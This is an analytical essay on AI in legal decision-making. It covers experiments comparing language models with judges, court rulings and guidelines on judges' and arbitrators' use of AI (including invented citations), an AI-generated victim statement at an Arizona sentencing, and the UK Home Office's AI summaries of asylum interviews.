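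The answer depends on where Parker sues. Wyoming's rule requires the court to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's looser standard favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived at the time.

If the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, a Wyoming court must apply Kansas law, and Parker gets $250,000. A South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law, and she gets $750,000. If the friends are Kansans who crash in Nebraska, she gets $750,000 under Wyoming's rule and the capped $250,000 under South Dakota's standard. Klerman and Spamann wrote each of these four versions twice, once with a more sympathetic Parker and once with a more sympathetic Rodgers, for eight in total. They varied details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or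 dealt drugs.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each of the eight versions 25 times. The table combines the two sympathy versions.

| Court | Accident | Both lived in | Award under the applicable law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | $250,000 | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | $750,000 | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | $750,000 | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
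| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | $250,000 | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 chose the outcome the experiment defined as correct in 100% of its rulings, compared with 52% for the judges. *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) had found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions.

The 52% depends heavily on how the judges were divided between the two states, because only 13 of the 61 had a Wyoming case. Ten of those 13 followed the rule, compared with 22 of the 48 who had to apply South Dakota's standard. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore mostly about how people and a model handle an open-ended standard.

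To test the result further, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was in an experiment and that someone had deliberately chosen the details about the parties. It still made no errors. They also asked it where the materials came from, in case the original paper was in its training data. GPT-5 could not identify the source, and more than once it confidently named the wrong scholar.

Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 50%. None of these models favoured the more sympathetic party. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always applied the law of the parties' home state, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming.

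### Error, noise or discretion

Klerman and Spamann counted every departure from the expected outcome as an error, and some of the 29 clearly were. Rodgers moved away after the accident, and 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected outcome reasoned that he and Parker lived in different states. Their residence at the time of the accident is what matters. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong rulings.

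Other departures may have been lawful uses of discretion. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to weigh, including the place of the injury, the place of the conduct and the parties' homes. An official comment adds only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that the standard allows just one answer. One judge chose Kansas law because the car rental, the crash and the medical treatment had all taken place there. A standard leaves room for this kind of weighing, although the same judge wrongly attributed Rodgers's years in Nebraska to a prison term.

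Some judges may also have thought the cap unjust. Only 31% applied it, though 46% should have under the experiment's answer key. Both Wyoming judges who avoided it cited an exception for public policy. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who had read a gruesome account of Parker's injuries did not want to leave her with a third of what the court said she had lost. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment, ruling that it violated the right to a jury trial.

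However, the pattern is not statistically significant, and it cannot explain why nine South Dakota judges applied the cap when the standard pointed to the full award. Spamann and Klerman (2023), summarising their experiment for a legal blog, report some bias towards plaintiffs. They also report that South Dakota judges tended to fall back on the place-of-accident rule, which most American courts used until the 1960s, and this would explain the nine decisions.

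The rest may be noise, meaning variation that no reason explains. The experiment cannot measure it, because each judge decided only once and might have ruled differently a week later. The judges also worked without clerks or colleagues, so they may do better in court.

Sympathy had apparently influenced the judges who heard the war-crimes appeal, but oddly it did not influence these judges, who applied the cap in 33% of cases when Rodgers was the more sympathetic party and in 29% when Parker was. Posner and Saran distinguish sympathy for a person from a belief about justice. A judge who dislikes drug dealers can still think a badly injured one should receive full compensation.

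The reason for the sympathy may also matter. Horvat's remorse is somewhat relevant to what he deserves, though not to whether he aided the crimes, while a job as a paramedic is irrelevant to what anyone is owed for an injury. If this explains the difference between the two experiments, the judges in the war-crimes case were making a moral judgment, but at the wrong stage, since remorse is normally a reason for a lighter sentence, not an acquittal. With samples this small, the difference could also be chance.

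### Whether the formalist is the better judge

Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-5 is a better judge than the 61 humans. In *Judge AI* they argue that GPT-4o cannot have judged better than the professionals, because it decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks students would be better judges. This argument is unconvincing, because experience may make judges careless as well as teach them when a rule leads to injustice, and it did not stop 14 of them from getting wrong where the parties lived. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) calls the judges' response to sympathy a bias, and *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski et al., 2015) points out that judges swear to put such feelings aside.

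Posner and Saran's other argument is better. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so a judge who always applies the rule will sometimes produce a result that almost everyone finds absurd or cruel. Judges who bend the rule avoid such results, help the law develop and maintain public confidence in it. On this view, a machine that always applied the rule could endanger the rule of law. Posner and Saran give the example of New York's bail law, which requires judges to consider only whether a defendant will flee. Many judges also consider public safety, and Posner and Saran think this partial subversion of the statute may be a normal part of a healthy legal system.

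The argument works best for departures that a judge admits to. When a supreme court strikes down a damages cap, it publishes its reasons, and lawyers and legislators can respond. The judges who reversed Horvat's conviction wrote nothing about his remorse, so the prosecution would have had nothing to answer. Posner and Saran see a similar difficulty in building a machine that judges as humans do. It would have to decide partly on moral grounds while giving purely legal reasons, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that. They suggest that AI might decide low-stakes disputes that only require applying a rule mechanically, subject to review by human judges.

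### Asking for a sentence

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) compares judges and models on how much punishment defendants deserve, which neither of the earlier experiments covered. In the study, 123 retired judges sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and so did models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did, and every model was closer to the judges' average sentence than a typical judge was.

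The study acknowledges that the correct sentence is unknown, but it treats closeness to the average as a minimal test of accuracy and concludes that well-prompted models may sentence more accurately than judges. This reasoning has some merit, because the average of a group is never further from the right answer than its members are on average, though it may be no closer. Suppose three judges give a man four, five and nine years, and he deserves three. The judges are wrong by one, two and six years, or three years on average. Their average sentence is six years, so a model that proposes six years is also wrong by three. The test would rate it perfectly accurate, although two of the three judges came closer to what he deserves. If judges as a group are too harsh, a model that matches their average will be too harsh as well.

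The pilot study *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026) used real cases and found that models' sentences correlated strongly with those courts had imposed. The sentences were also similar from one model to another, and changed little when a model was given the same case again. These results could make the models useful for spotting a sentence that is out of line with others.

### Attempts to make a model merciful

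Posner and Saran tried several ways to make GPT-4o judge the war-crimes appeal more like the human judges. They told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should too, but it still did not treat the two defendants significantly differently. In one ruling it called Horvat's reconciliation work notable, but wrote that this did "not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld his conviction again, this time giving policy reasons.

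GPT-4o could still describe a different kind of judging. Posner and Saran gave it a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cave explorers who killed and ate a companion. When they asked how those judges would rule on Horvat, the model predicted that two would reverse his conviction.

The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers only when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of as a judge. They regard this as a step towards the human judges. By their own description, though, the model was less lenient towards the sympathetic defendant, Horvat, whose conviction it agreed with more often.

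Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the same limits on a larger scale, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the rule against the justice of the case. The models mostly failed to do this, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law and disregarding the law when told to do justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy, but remained far more rigid than the humans.

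If this holds for newer models, whoever writes the instructions chooses between law and justice for every defendant at once, before seeing any of them, whereas a merciful judge decides to spare a particular person after hearing the case. Instructions can also leave little room for mercy. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) had models sentence defendants under Chinese law. Its prompt told them to assume there was no remorse unless the prosecutor had mentioned it, and to give the length of a prison term only as a number of months.

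Even when a model is told of a defendant's remorse, whether this helps the defendant depends on the model. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used models as simulated jurors and varied what defendants said to them. Remorse made judgments less severe in DeepSeek's models, Gemini and some versions of GPT. It tended to make them more severe in Grok and a few other versions of GPT, apparently because these models treated regret as an admission of guilt. Remorse made no difference in half the models.

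### Asking the same question again

Consistency is the main advantage that supporters claim for machine judges. GPT-5's 200 matching rulings seem to confirm it, but other models have been less consistent. Posner and Saran cite work by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a series of hypothetical disputes. The models often changed their answers when asked exactly the same question again, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero. Some were unstable on as many as half the questions. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 runs of GPT-4o on the war-crimes appeal, using the same random seeds, 24 came out differently, although the overall pattern held.

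These were older models, and newer ones may be steadier. The type of question probably matters too. A careful reader could find the answer to the car accident case in the file, but instability is more likely when the arguments are evenly balanced, and those are also the cases where a judge has the most discretion.

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi found that models were highly sensitive to the wording of a question and that different models often disagreed. Stein et al. (2026) examined experiments that use language models to interpret contracts and statutes, and judged the results brittle and frequently arbitrary. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found, by contrast, that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the researchers varied the model, its settings and the prompt. It also recalculated Choi's figures and found that his models were 20 to 24 percentage points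 away from the average human answer, about as far as a typical person, who was 21 to 23 points away.

Human sentencing is also inconsistent. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) cites a 2006 experiment in which experienced legal professionals shifted their sentences towards numbers they knew were random, in one case the result of two dice they had thrown themselves.

A model that avoids this kind of variation treats like cases alike, but it also repeats its mistakes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as how much notice a landlord should give or how long a traffic stop should last. The models' answers were mostly within the human range but varied far less. On the landlord question, nearly all of them gave the same number, so someone who disagreed with it would find little support by consulting a second model. In the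 car accident case, three of the 13 judges who had to apply Wyoming's rule got it wrong, while GPT-4.1 got it wrong every time.

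## Judges who use AI to write their rulings

Outside experiments, a language model usually contributes to a ruling when the judge or her staff use it to search, summarise or write. The parties receive a signed document, and an odd mistake may be the only clue that a machine wrote part of it.

### A judge accused of leaving the decision to AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer with a family case in Nevada, thought he had found such a mistake. Judge Mari Parlade had denied five of his motions together as frivolous, on the ground that they lacked the "memorandum of points and authorities" required by local rules. As Yona recounts in *No Can Sue*, Phillips replied that his motions did include the phrase, but not in capital letters. He inferred that Parlade had left the motions to an AI and not checked the result. He sued her in federal court, alleging that she had "delegated 100% of her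 decision-making duties".

This is weak evidence. A hurried person could also have missed the phrase, and a simple text search would be more likely than a language model to miss it because of the lower-case letters. A magistrate judge also noted in an *Order to Show Cause* (2025) that this was at least the tenth federal case Phillips had brought over alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and that he had won none.

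On 12 August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the suit without deciding whether Parlade had used AI. Judicial immunity prevents people from suing judges over their rulings, even wrong or malicious ones, unless the judge clearly lacked jurisdiction or the act was not judicial. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought could not be a judicial act. The court answered that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function", as quoted in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made* (Berman, 2026). Parlade's ruling also concerned a case pending before her, and nobody alleged that anything had happened outside her chambers. The test concerns the kind of act, not how the judge arrived at it, so a ruling written entirely by a machine could still count as a judicial act.

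Judicial immunity protects judges from lawsuits, but it also makes it harder for them to disown what they sign. If the ruling was a judicial act, it was Parlade's, whatever produced the text. In principle, she must still give the reasons for the decision, even though she is immune. According to a history of the doctrine from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, losing litigants in England once asked for a fine against the judge, and immunity arose after appeals gave them another remedy. Immunity therefore relies on appeals to expose bad decisions. An appeal court can tell whether the written reasons are sound, but it is unlikely to discover whether the judge ever held them.

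### Invented authorities in Quebec

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited case law that did not exist. According to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*, the judgment was in a commercial fraud case worth more than $120 million, and the defendants are appealing. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI.

The following month the same court ruled on a better documented case. It involved an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the parties choose, rather than a judge. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a care home claimed about $1.2 million for the period before its first resident arrived. The contract allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, but the notice came almost three years after the health authority refused to pay. The arbitrator rejected the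 claim as late. He cited one article and four decisions to show that such a deadline was valid, but none of them exists.

Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award, although he saw nothing unlawful in the outcome. In Quebec an arbitrator's mistake of law is not a ground for annulment, and the Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. But the parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his decision. Every legal source supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning was fictitious, so Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to AI and failed to review what it produced. Sheehan added that more limited use of AI, or an error on a minor point, might not justify annulment.

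Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) describes the annulment as the first Canadian decision on a decision-maker's use of AI. The new arbitrator may well reject the claim again. But an arbitrator in another dispute had reached a different result on the same question, so the first arbitrator might have changed his mind if he had looked for real cases.

### What judges may hand over

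On 31 August 2026 the chief judges of Quebec's courts signed joint guidelines, which the Cour supérieure du Québec published as *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*. The guidelines recommend that judges not use generative AI to analyse facts, assess evidence or credibility, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Judges may use it to correct or translate text they have written, search a document they supply, put facts they have already identified in chronological order, or produce a strictly descriptive summary.

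Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, takes this to mean that a judge may have AI polish reasons she has already worked out. But the guidelines exclude draft judgments even from language correction, and advise judges not to give AI tools any drafts or notes on current cases.

The permission to summarise is the hardest part of the guidelines to apply. They distinguish descriptive selection, which reproduces what someone said and in what order, from normative selection, which determines what is relevant or credible and belongs to the judge alone. But an accurate summary can still involve normative selection, as did the one that left out the Ethiopian woman's explanation of her two dates. A judge who followed the guidelines and checked the summary against the whole interview would find the omission, but would save little time. The guidelines acknowledge that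 checking can cancel out the time saved.

On responsibility, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (CFJC Today, 2026) quotes the courts in translation: "No error can be attributed to the tool used." However, judges do not have to disclose that they used AI, and Lee points out that this leaves the parties' lawyers to detect it by checking citations. Lawyers can find an invented case this way, but not an argument that looks sound but that the judge never examined.

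The Superior Court had already tried a narrow set of tools in its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), which gave 22 volunteer judges nine specialised assistants for 98 days, for tasks such as translation and finding articles of the Civil Code. The judges could not use them to draft judgments. More than half of the 893 sessions were with the writing assistant. In tests, the citation-checking assistant produced a hallucination, meaning that it made something up. No judge reported that AI had influenced a decision, but this evidence has the same weakness as the trial judge's statement in *Loomis*.

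India, with more than 56 million pending cases, has taken a different approach in draft rules that its Supreme Court opened to public comment in June 2026. Chambers and Partners notes that an Indian trial court had earlier relied on precedents invented by AI. The blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) describes a list of prohibitions that no authority could relax. AI could not decide cases, pass sentence, judge a witness's credibility or produce any risk scores, which would exclude both COMPAS and the PSA. The draft appears more permissive about writing than Quebec's guidelines, since Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* lists drafting among the permitted uses. If this covers a judge's reasons, a judge could have AI write the justification for a prison term, even though AI could not propose the term itself.

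Canada's judicial council now sorts judges' uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited, according to Vernier's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le CSPJ encadre l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle par les juges* (2026) describes a Moroccan circular that confines AI to preparatory work.

### Why it matters who writes the reasons

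Sheehan quoted Quebec's Court of Appeal, which observed that people who try to write reasons for a first impression often discover that it was wrong. Suppose the judge sentencing the 22-year-old burglar has settled on 18 months, mainly because of his record. She starts to write that he has ignored every earlier chance, checks the file for details, and sees that two of his three convictions date from when he was 15 and living in care. She can no longer honestly make that claim, and she reduces the term to 12 months.

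If she had given a model the file and asked it to justify 18 months, it would probably have done so, and it might even have explained why the convictions still counted despite his age at the time. It would have justified 12 months just as fluently. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it kept the same outcome but gave different reasons.

The judge could read the draft critically before signing it, but she would only have to find nothing wrong with it, not make the argument work herself as she would when writing. She may end up signing reasons that would justify the sentence but that she never held, and she would have to consult the ruling to tell the burglar why he got 18 months. Legal scholar Richard Re, whom Sheehan also quotes, says people often think an opinion has full authority only if the court itself has offered an adequate justification, even if someone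 else could have supplied one.

The Court of Appeal's statement that conclusions often change during drafting rests on judges' experience, and nobody seems to have counted how many do. Judges who write their own reasons may also leave out what influenced them. None of the judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned the sympathy that had apparently swayed them.

A judge can also adopt reasons that someone else wrote. Lee discusses *Cojocaru*, in which a Canadian trial judge had copied long passages from the plaintiffs' submissions almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying invalidates a judgment only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently. Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That is not obvious, because a party's lawyer wants to win and in that respect is a worse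 source than a model. The stronger objection is that nobody has argued against the model's draft, whereas the defendants in *Cojocaru* could answer the plaintiffs' submissions before the judge copied them.

A judge who works out her reasons before asking AI for help with the wording has already tested her conclusion, so much depends on the order in which she does these things. Judges can use an optional checklist attached to the Quebec guidelines to confirm that they formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it.

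### The comparison with clerks

Clerks have long drafted rulings, and few people think a judge neglects her duty by signing a clerk's draft. Sheehan's judgment allows decision-makers to use clerks and researchers as long as they remain responsible for the writing. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) bars judges from delegating the power to decide to either an assistant or a computer program. The use of clerks is a serious reply to the argument about drafting, because if writing reasons exposes errors, a judge who leaves the writing to a clerk loses that benefit too.

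When a clerk drafts the ruling, though, someone in chambers still has to make the reasoning coherent. A clerk who notices that the burglar was 15 can tell the judge that 18 months looks hard to defend. A model can look for weaknesses if asked, and may do it very well, but a judge who asks only for a justification is likely to get one.

Judges also have better grounds for trusting a clerk's citations than a language model's. A clerk would find it hard to write a convincing paragraph about a case without having read it, so the paragraph is fair evidence that the case exists. It is much weaker evidence when a language model wrote it.

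Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew opinions in 2025 because of invented citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) attributes the errors to an intern and a law clerk who had used AI, and to judges who did not catch them. Here the staff used AI themselves, whereas people who compare AI to a law clerk usually imagine it replacing one. The judges read the drafts with the trust they would give to human work. Court rules that regulate only judges' own use of AI will not cover such cases.

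Appeal judges have also worried about appearances. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI as an adjunct to his work on an election case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court warned that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their judgment. The court probably would not have given the same warning if the interview had been about his law clerks.

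### A dead man's forgiveness

*State v. Horcasitas*, decided in Arizona on 30 September 2026, is about AI as evidence, not the delegation of judgment. The judge chose the sentence without advice from any program. In November 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey, who had got out of his truck at a red light and walked towards Horcasitas's car. A jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him, speaking in his voice, addressed Horcasitas and expressed forgiveness.

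According to The Copper Courier, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, which reflected her view that he was a forgiving person. PetaPixel's *Slain Man’s AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025) quotes her as saying, "Our goal was to make the judge cry." The judge praised the video, called it genuine and treated the forgiveness as coming from Pelkey's heart, then imposed a sentence of ten and a half years.

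*AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. The court did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the video, but it found the synthetic part unreliable because that part presented what his sister imagined as his own words. The state and the family had argued that the video clearly credited her (*Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, Mealey's, 2026). The court held that this disclosure did not fix the problem. The sentencing judge's remarks support that holding, since he knew the video was artificial and still spoke of the forgiveness as Pelkey's.

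The false attribution is especially serious because the message forgave Horcasitas for killing Pelkey, and only Pelkey could do that. Wales could tell the court that her brother would have forgiven his killer, and she may have been right, but that would have been a prediction. Even a message of mercy can hurt the defendant, because a victim who appears alive and generous can make the killing look worse.

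The appeal court could not determine exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but it found that the judge had relied on it and that this had made the hearing fundamentally unfair. It reached this conclusion even though Horcasitas had not objected at the time and so faced a stricter standard on appeal. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin court accepted the judge's assurance that the score had made no difference. The Arizona court objected to the attribution, so Pelkey's family should still be able to describe him as a forgiving man at the new hearing if they speak in their own names.

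## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

Quebec's judges may ask AI to summarise a document as long as the result is strictly descriptive. In April 2026, the United Kingdom's interior ministry, the Home Office, gave all the caseworkers who decide asylum claims a language model tool that summarises applicants' interviews. The summary proposes no decision, and ministers say caseworkers use it as an aid and still read all the evidence themselves. If they don't, the summary may be the only version of an applicant's story they know.

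### From interview to decision

Suppose the Ethiopian woman claims asylum in Britain. At a short screening interview, an official asks who she is, how she travelled and, briefly, why she cannot go home. Later, a caseworker uses the first of two AI tools, Asylum Policy Search, to prepare for her main interview. The chat program finds and summarises passages in the Home Office's country notes, which describe conditions in a country and provide the policy basis for decisions. The caseworker might ask it whether the Ethiopian army detains relatives of opposition members. All asylum decision-makers have had the tool since July 2025.

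The Home Office introduced a two-hour format for the main interview in 2023. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, found that more than half of interviews in the six months to November 2025 ran longer. His report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), also describes case files in which caseworkers asked applicants to limit their answers and did not properly explore important facts. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it has allowed at least two and a half hours, and up to three where necessary. A summary of an interview cannot include what the applicant had no time to say.

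The interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The second tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses it into a short document for the caseworker. The caseworker then compares the applicant's account with the country notes, decides how much of the account to believe and writes the decision. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they may not see the summary, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026).

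The asylum backlog gives the Home Office a reason to want interviews read faster. The Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* puts the backlog of initial decisions for 2025 at 64,426, more than half of which had been waiting for over six months.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried out both tools in 2024, in decision-making units that it chose because they were available. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives these figures:

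| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses | 26 of 60, then 6 of 45 | 39 of 50 |
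| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |

Caseworkers who had an AI summary reviewed the interview transcript 32% faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. A policy search tool saved them about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while they wrote the decision.

The Home Office used survey answers from 26 people and discarded the six responses from the second phase. Of the 26, 77% said that a summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. Some complained that it did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is six people if the figure comes from the same survey, as it seems to.

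Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested only summaries that a specialist had approved. It does not show what caseworkers would have done with the withdrawn summaries, which were the most likely to cause wrong decisions. The 23 minutes also exclude the time the specialists spent reading.

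Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group using Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system, to see whether the tools affected the quality of decisions. They found similar shares of sound decisions in both groups and did not attribute any faults to the summaries. This is some evidence that the summaries did no great harm, but Calibre is an imprecise measure. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from its records that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Reviewers also could trace a bad decision to a sentence missing from the summary only by comparing the summary with the transcript.

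Tuckett's figures also support the case for the tool. If nearly half of decisions fell short when hardly anyone had a summary, an imperfect summary should not be judged against a careful official who remembers all 50 pages.

### Why caseworkers cannot report their own influence

None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the summary pilot felt that a summary had influenced a decision, or could have done. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not influenced decision-making, though it acknowledged that all its methods relied on self-reporting. The trial judge in *Loomis* gave similar assurances about the defendant's risk score, and the same doubt applies here. The caseworkers also knew that the tool was not supposed to affect their decisions, so it would have been awkward to admit that it had.

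A further problem with summaries is that a caseworker may not know what they leave out. Loomis's judge at least knew that he had seen a score, but a caseworker who never learns of an applicant's explanation cannot report that its absence changed her mind.

An experiment could avoid this problem. The Home Office could give many caseworkers the same transcript from a past interview, also give half of them a summary that omits one important explanation, and compare the two groups' refusal rates. If caseworkers read everything, the rates should be about the same. It could instead assign summaries to live cases at random, as the researchers in Dane County did with the bail score, but it would then need a better measure of quality than Calibre.

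### Summaries in live use

On 10 April 2026, shortly before the launch, an MP asked for the asylum tools' error rates. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), the responsible minister's written answer, cited the 9% and 23% figures from the pilot. Better information came out in October 2026, after the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group spent six months pursuing the Home Office with parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Its report, *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, identifies the model behind both tools as GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tested on the war-crimes appeal.

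Home Office specialists had checked 203 live summaries by the end of July. According to Illingworth, who read some of the disclosures, they passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that fail or that specialists flag go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group as giving both 22% and 15% as failure rates. The lower figure is 30 out of 203, and is probably the safer one if the second reviewers were correcting the first.

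Both rates are well above the pilot's 9%, but they measure something different. In the pilot, specialists withdrew a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. In live use, they fail it if they find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. Relevance, one of the marking form's five criteria, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but Illingworth found that a low score for it cannot fail a summary. A specialist could still call a summary with a glaring omission useless for orientation, but the live test looks more lenient on omissions than the pilot's, so the higher failure rate is worrying. However, if the specialists chose the 203 summaries because they already looked doubtful, 22% is too high for summaries in general.

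Open Rights Group also reports that the Home Office checked 0.3% of the summaries it generated between April and July. This figure is less solid, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The 0.3% comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by an estimated 70,000 cases, which is four months at an average of 17,515. The true share is probably higher, because not every case handled in a month produces a new summary, and the tool started only on 27 April and so ran for about three months. But even if there were only 10,000 summaries, the specialists checked about 2% of them, whereas in the pilot they checked them all.

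Caseworkers could report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. As Illingworth says, people under-report through voluntary channels, so this count does not show how many summaries were bad. It does suggest that caseworkers either miss most of the faults specialists would find or do not report them, and in either case they would be a weak safeguard.

Ministers defend the tools mainly as a way to save time. According to EIN, Open Rights Group found that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. These figures show that saving 23 minutes on a transcript need not make the system faster, though they do not show that the tools slow it down, because staff numbers, the mix of cases and pressure to improve quality all affect them.

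### Searching for country policy

The policy search has had less scrutiny. In the pilot, 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately and 5% were not, but these figures do not measure how often it was right. When Tuckett's inspectors surveyed caseworkers in the summer of 2025, 95 of 252 had used the policy search. Asked about AI tools in general, 55 agreed that they had made them more productive and 38 disagreed. Tuckett describes the policy search's effectiveness and reliability as varied. In August 2026 a minister confirmed that the Home Office had stopped testing the tool.

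A single error about country policy can decide an asylum claim. In July 2026 a senior judge found that the Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child on the basis of an official note that had probably never existed. According to *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026), the woman says she fled a forced marriage, and the supposed note described their return as safe. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports that the Home Office later produced an unpublished internal note, but it did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for women in her position.

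Nothing reported so far links either tool to this refusal. Tuckett's inspectors had found caseworkers using Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters against Home Office rules, so possible explanations include an unapproved program and a human mistake. A lawyer can discover that a note does not exist, but would find it much harder to discover that a caseworker had read an accurate answer about Morocco that left out the paragraph on forced marriage.

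### A refusal that turns on page 41

An invented transcript helps show how a summary can decide a claim. At her main interview, an Ethiopian woman says that soldiers held her for nine days, which she did not mention at screening. On page 9, the interviewer asks why she left this out, and she answers that the screening official had told her to keep it short.

On page 41, after a break, she comes back to the question. The interpreter at screening was a man from her home town who knew her husband's family. She was afraid he would tell them what the guards had done to her.

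The tool's summary reads: "The applicant states that soldiers detained her for nine days. She did not disclose this at screening and says she had been asked to be brief." Both sentences are accurate, but the detention is the centre of her claim and takes five seconds to mention, so "asked to be brief" sounds like an excuse. A caseworker who has only the summary may well conclude that she invented the detention after screening to strengthen her case. He is then likely to doubt the rest of her account and refuse the claim.

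Page 41 changes how strongly her silence at screening counts as evidence. Someone who made up the detention later would have said nothing about it at screening, but so would someone who had been detained and recognised the interpreter. If silence is about equally likely in both cases, it hardly counts against her. The caseworker might still disbelieve her after reading page 41, perhaps because she gave two explanations instead of one. But he would have considered her real answer, and a lawyer could ask him why he rejected it.

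This summary would probably pass under the live marking form. It contains no false statement, so it does well on consistency, and it is useful for orientation because the caseworker can see from it what the claim is about. It loses marks only on relevance, and a summary cannot fail on relevance.

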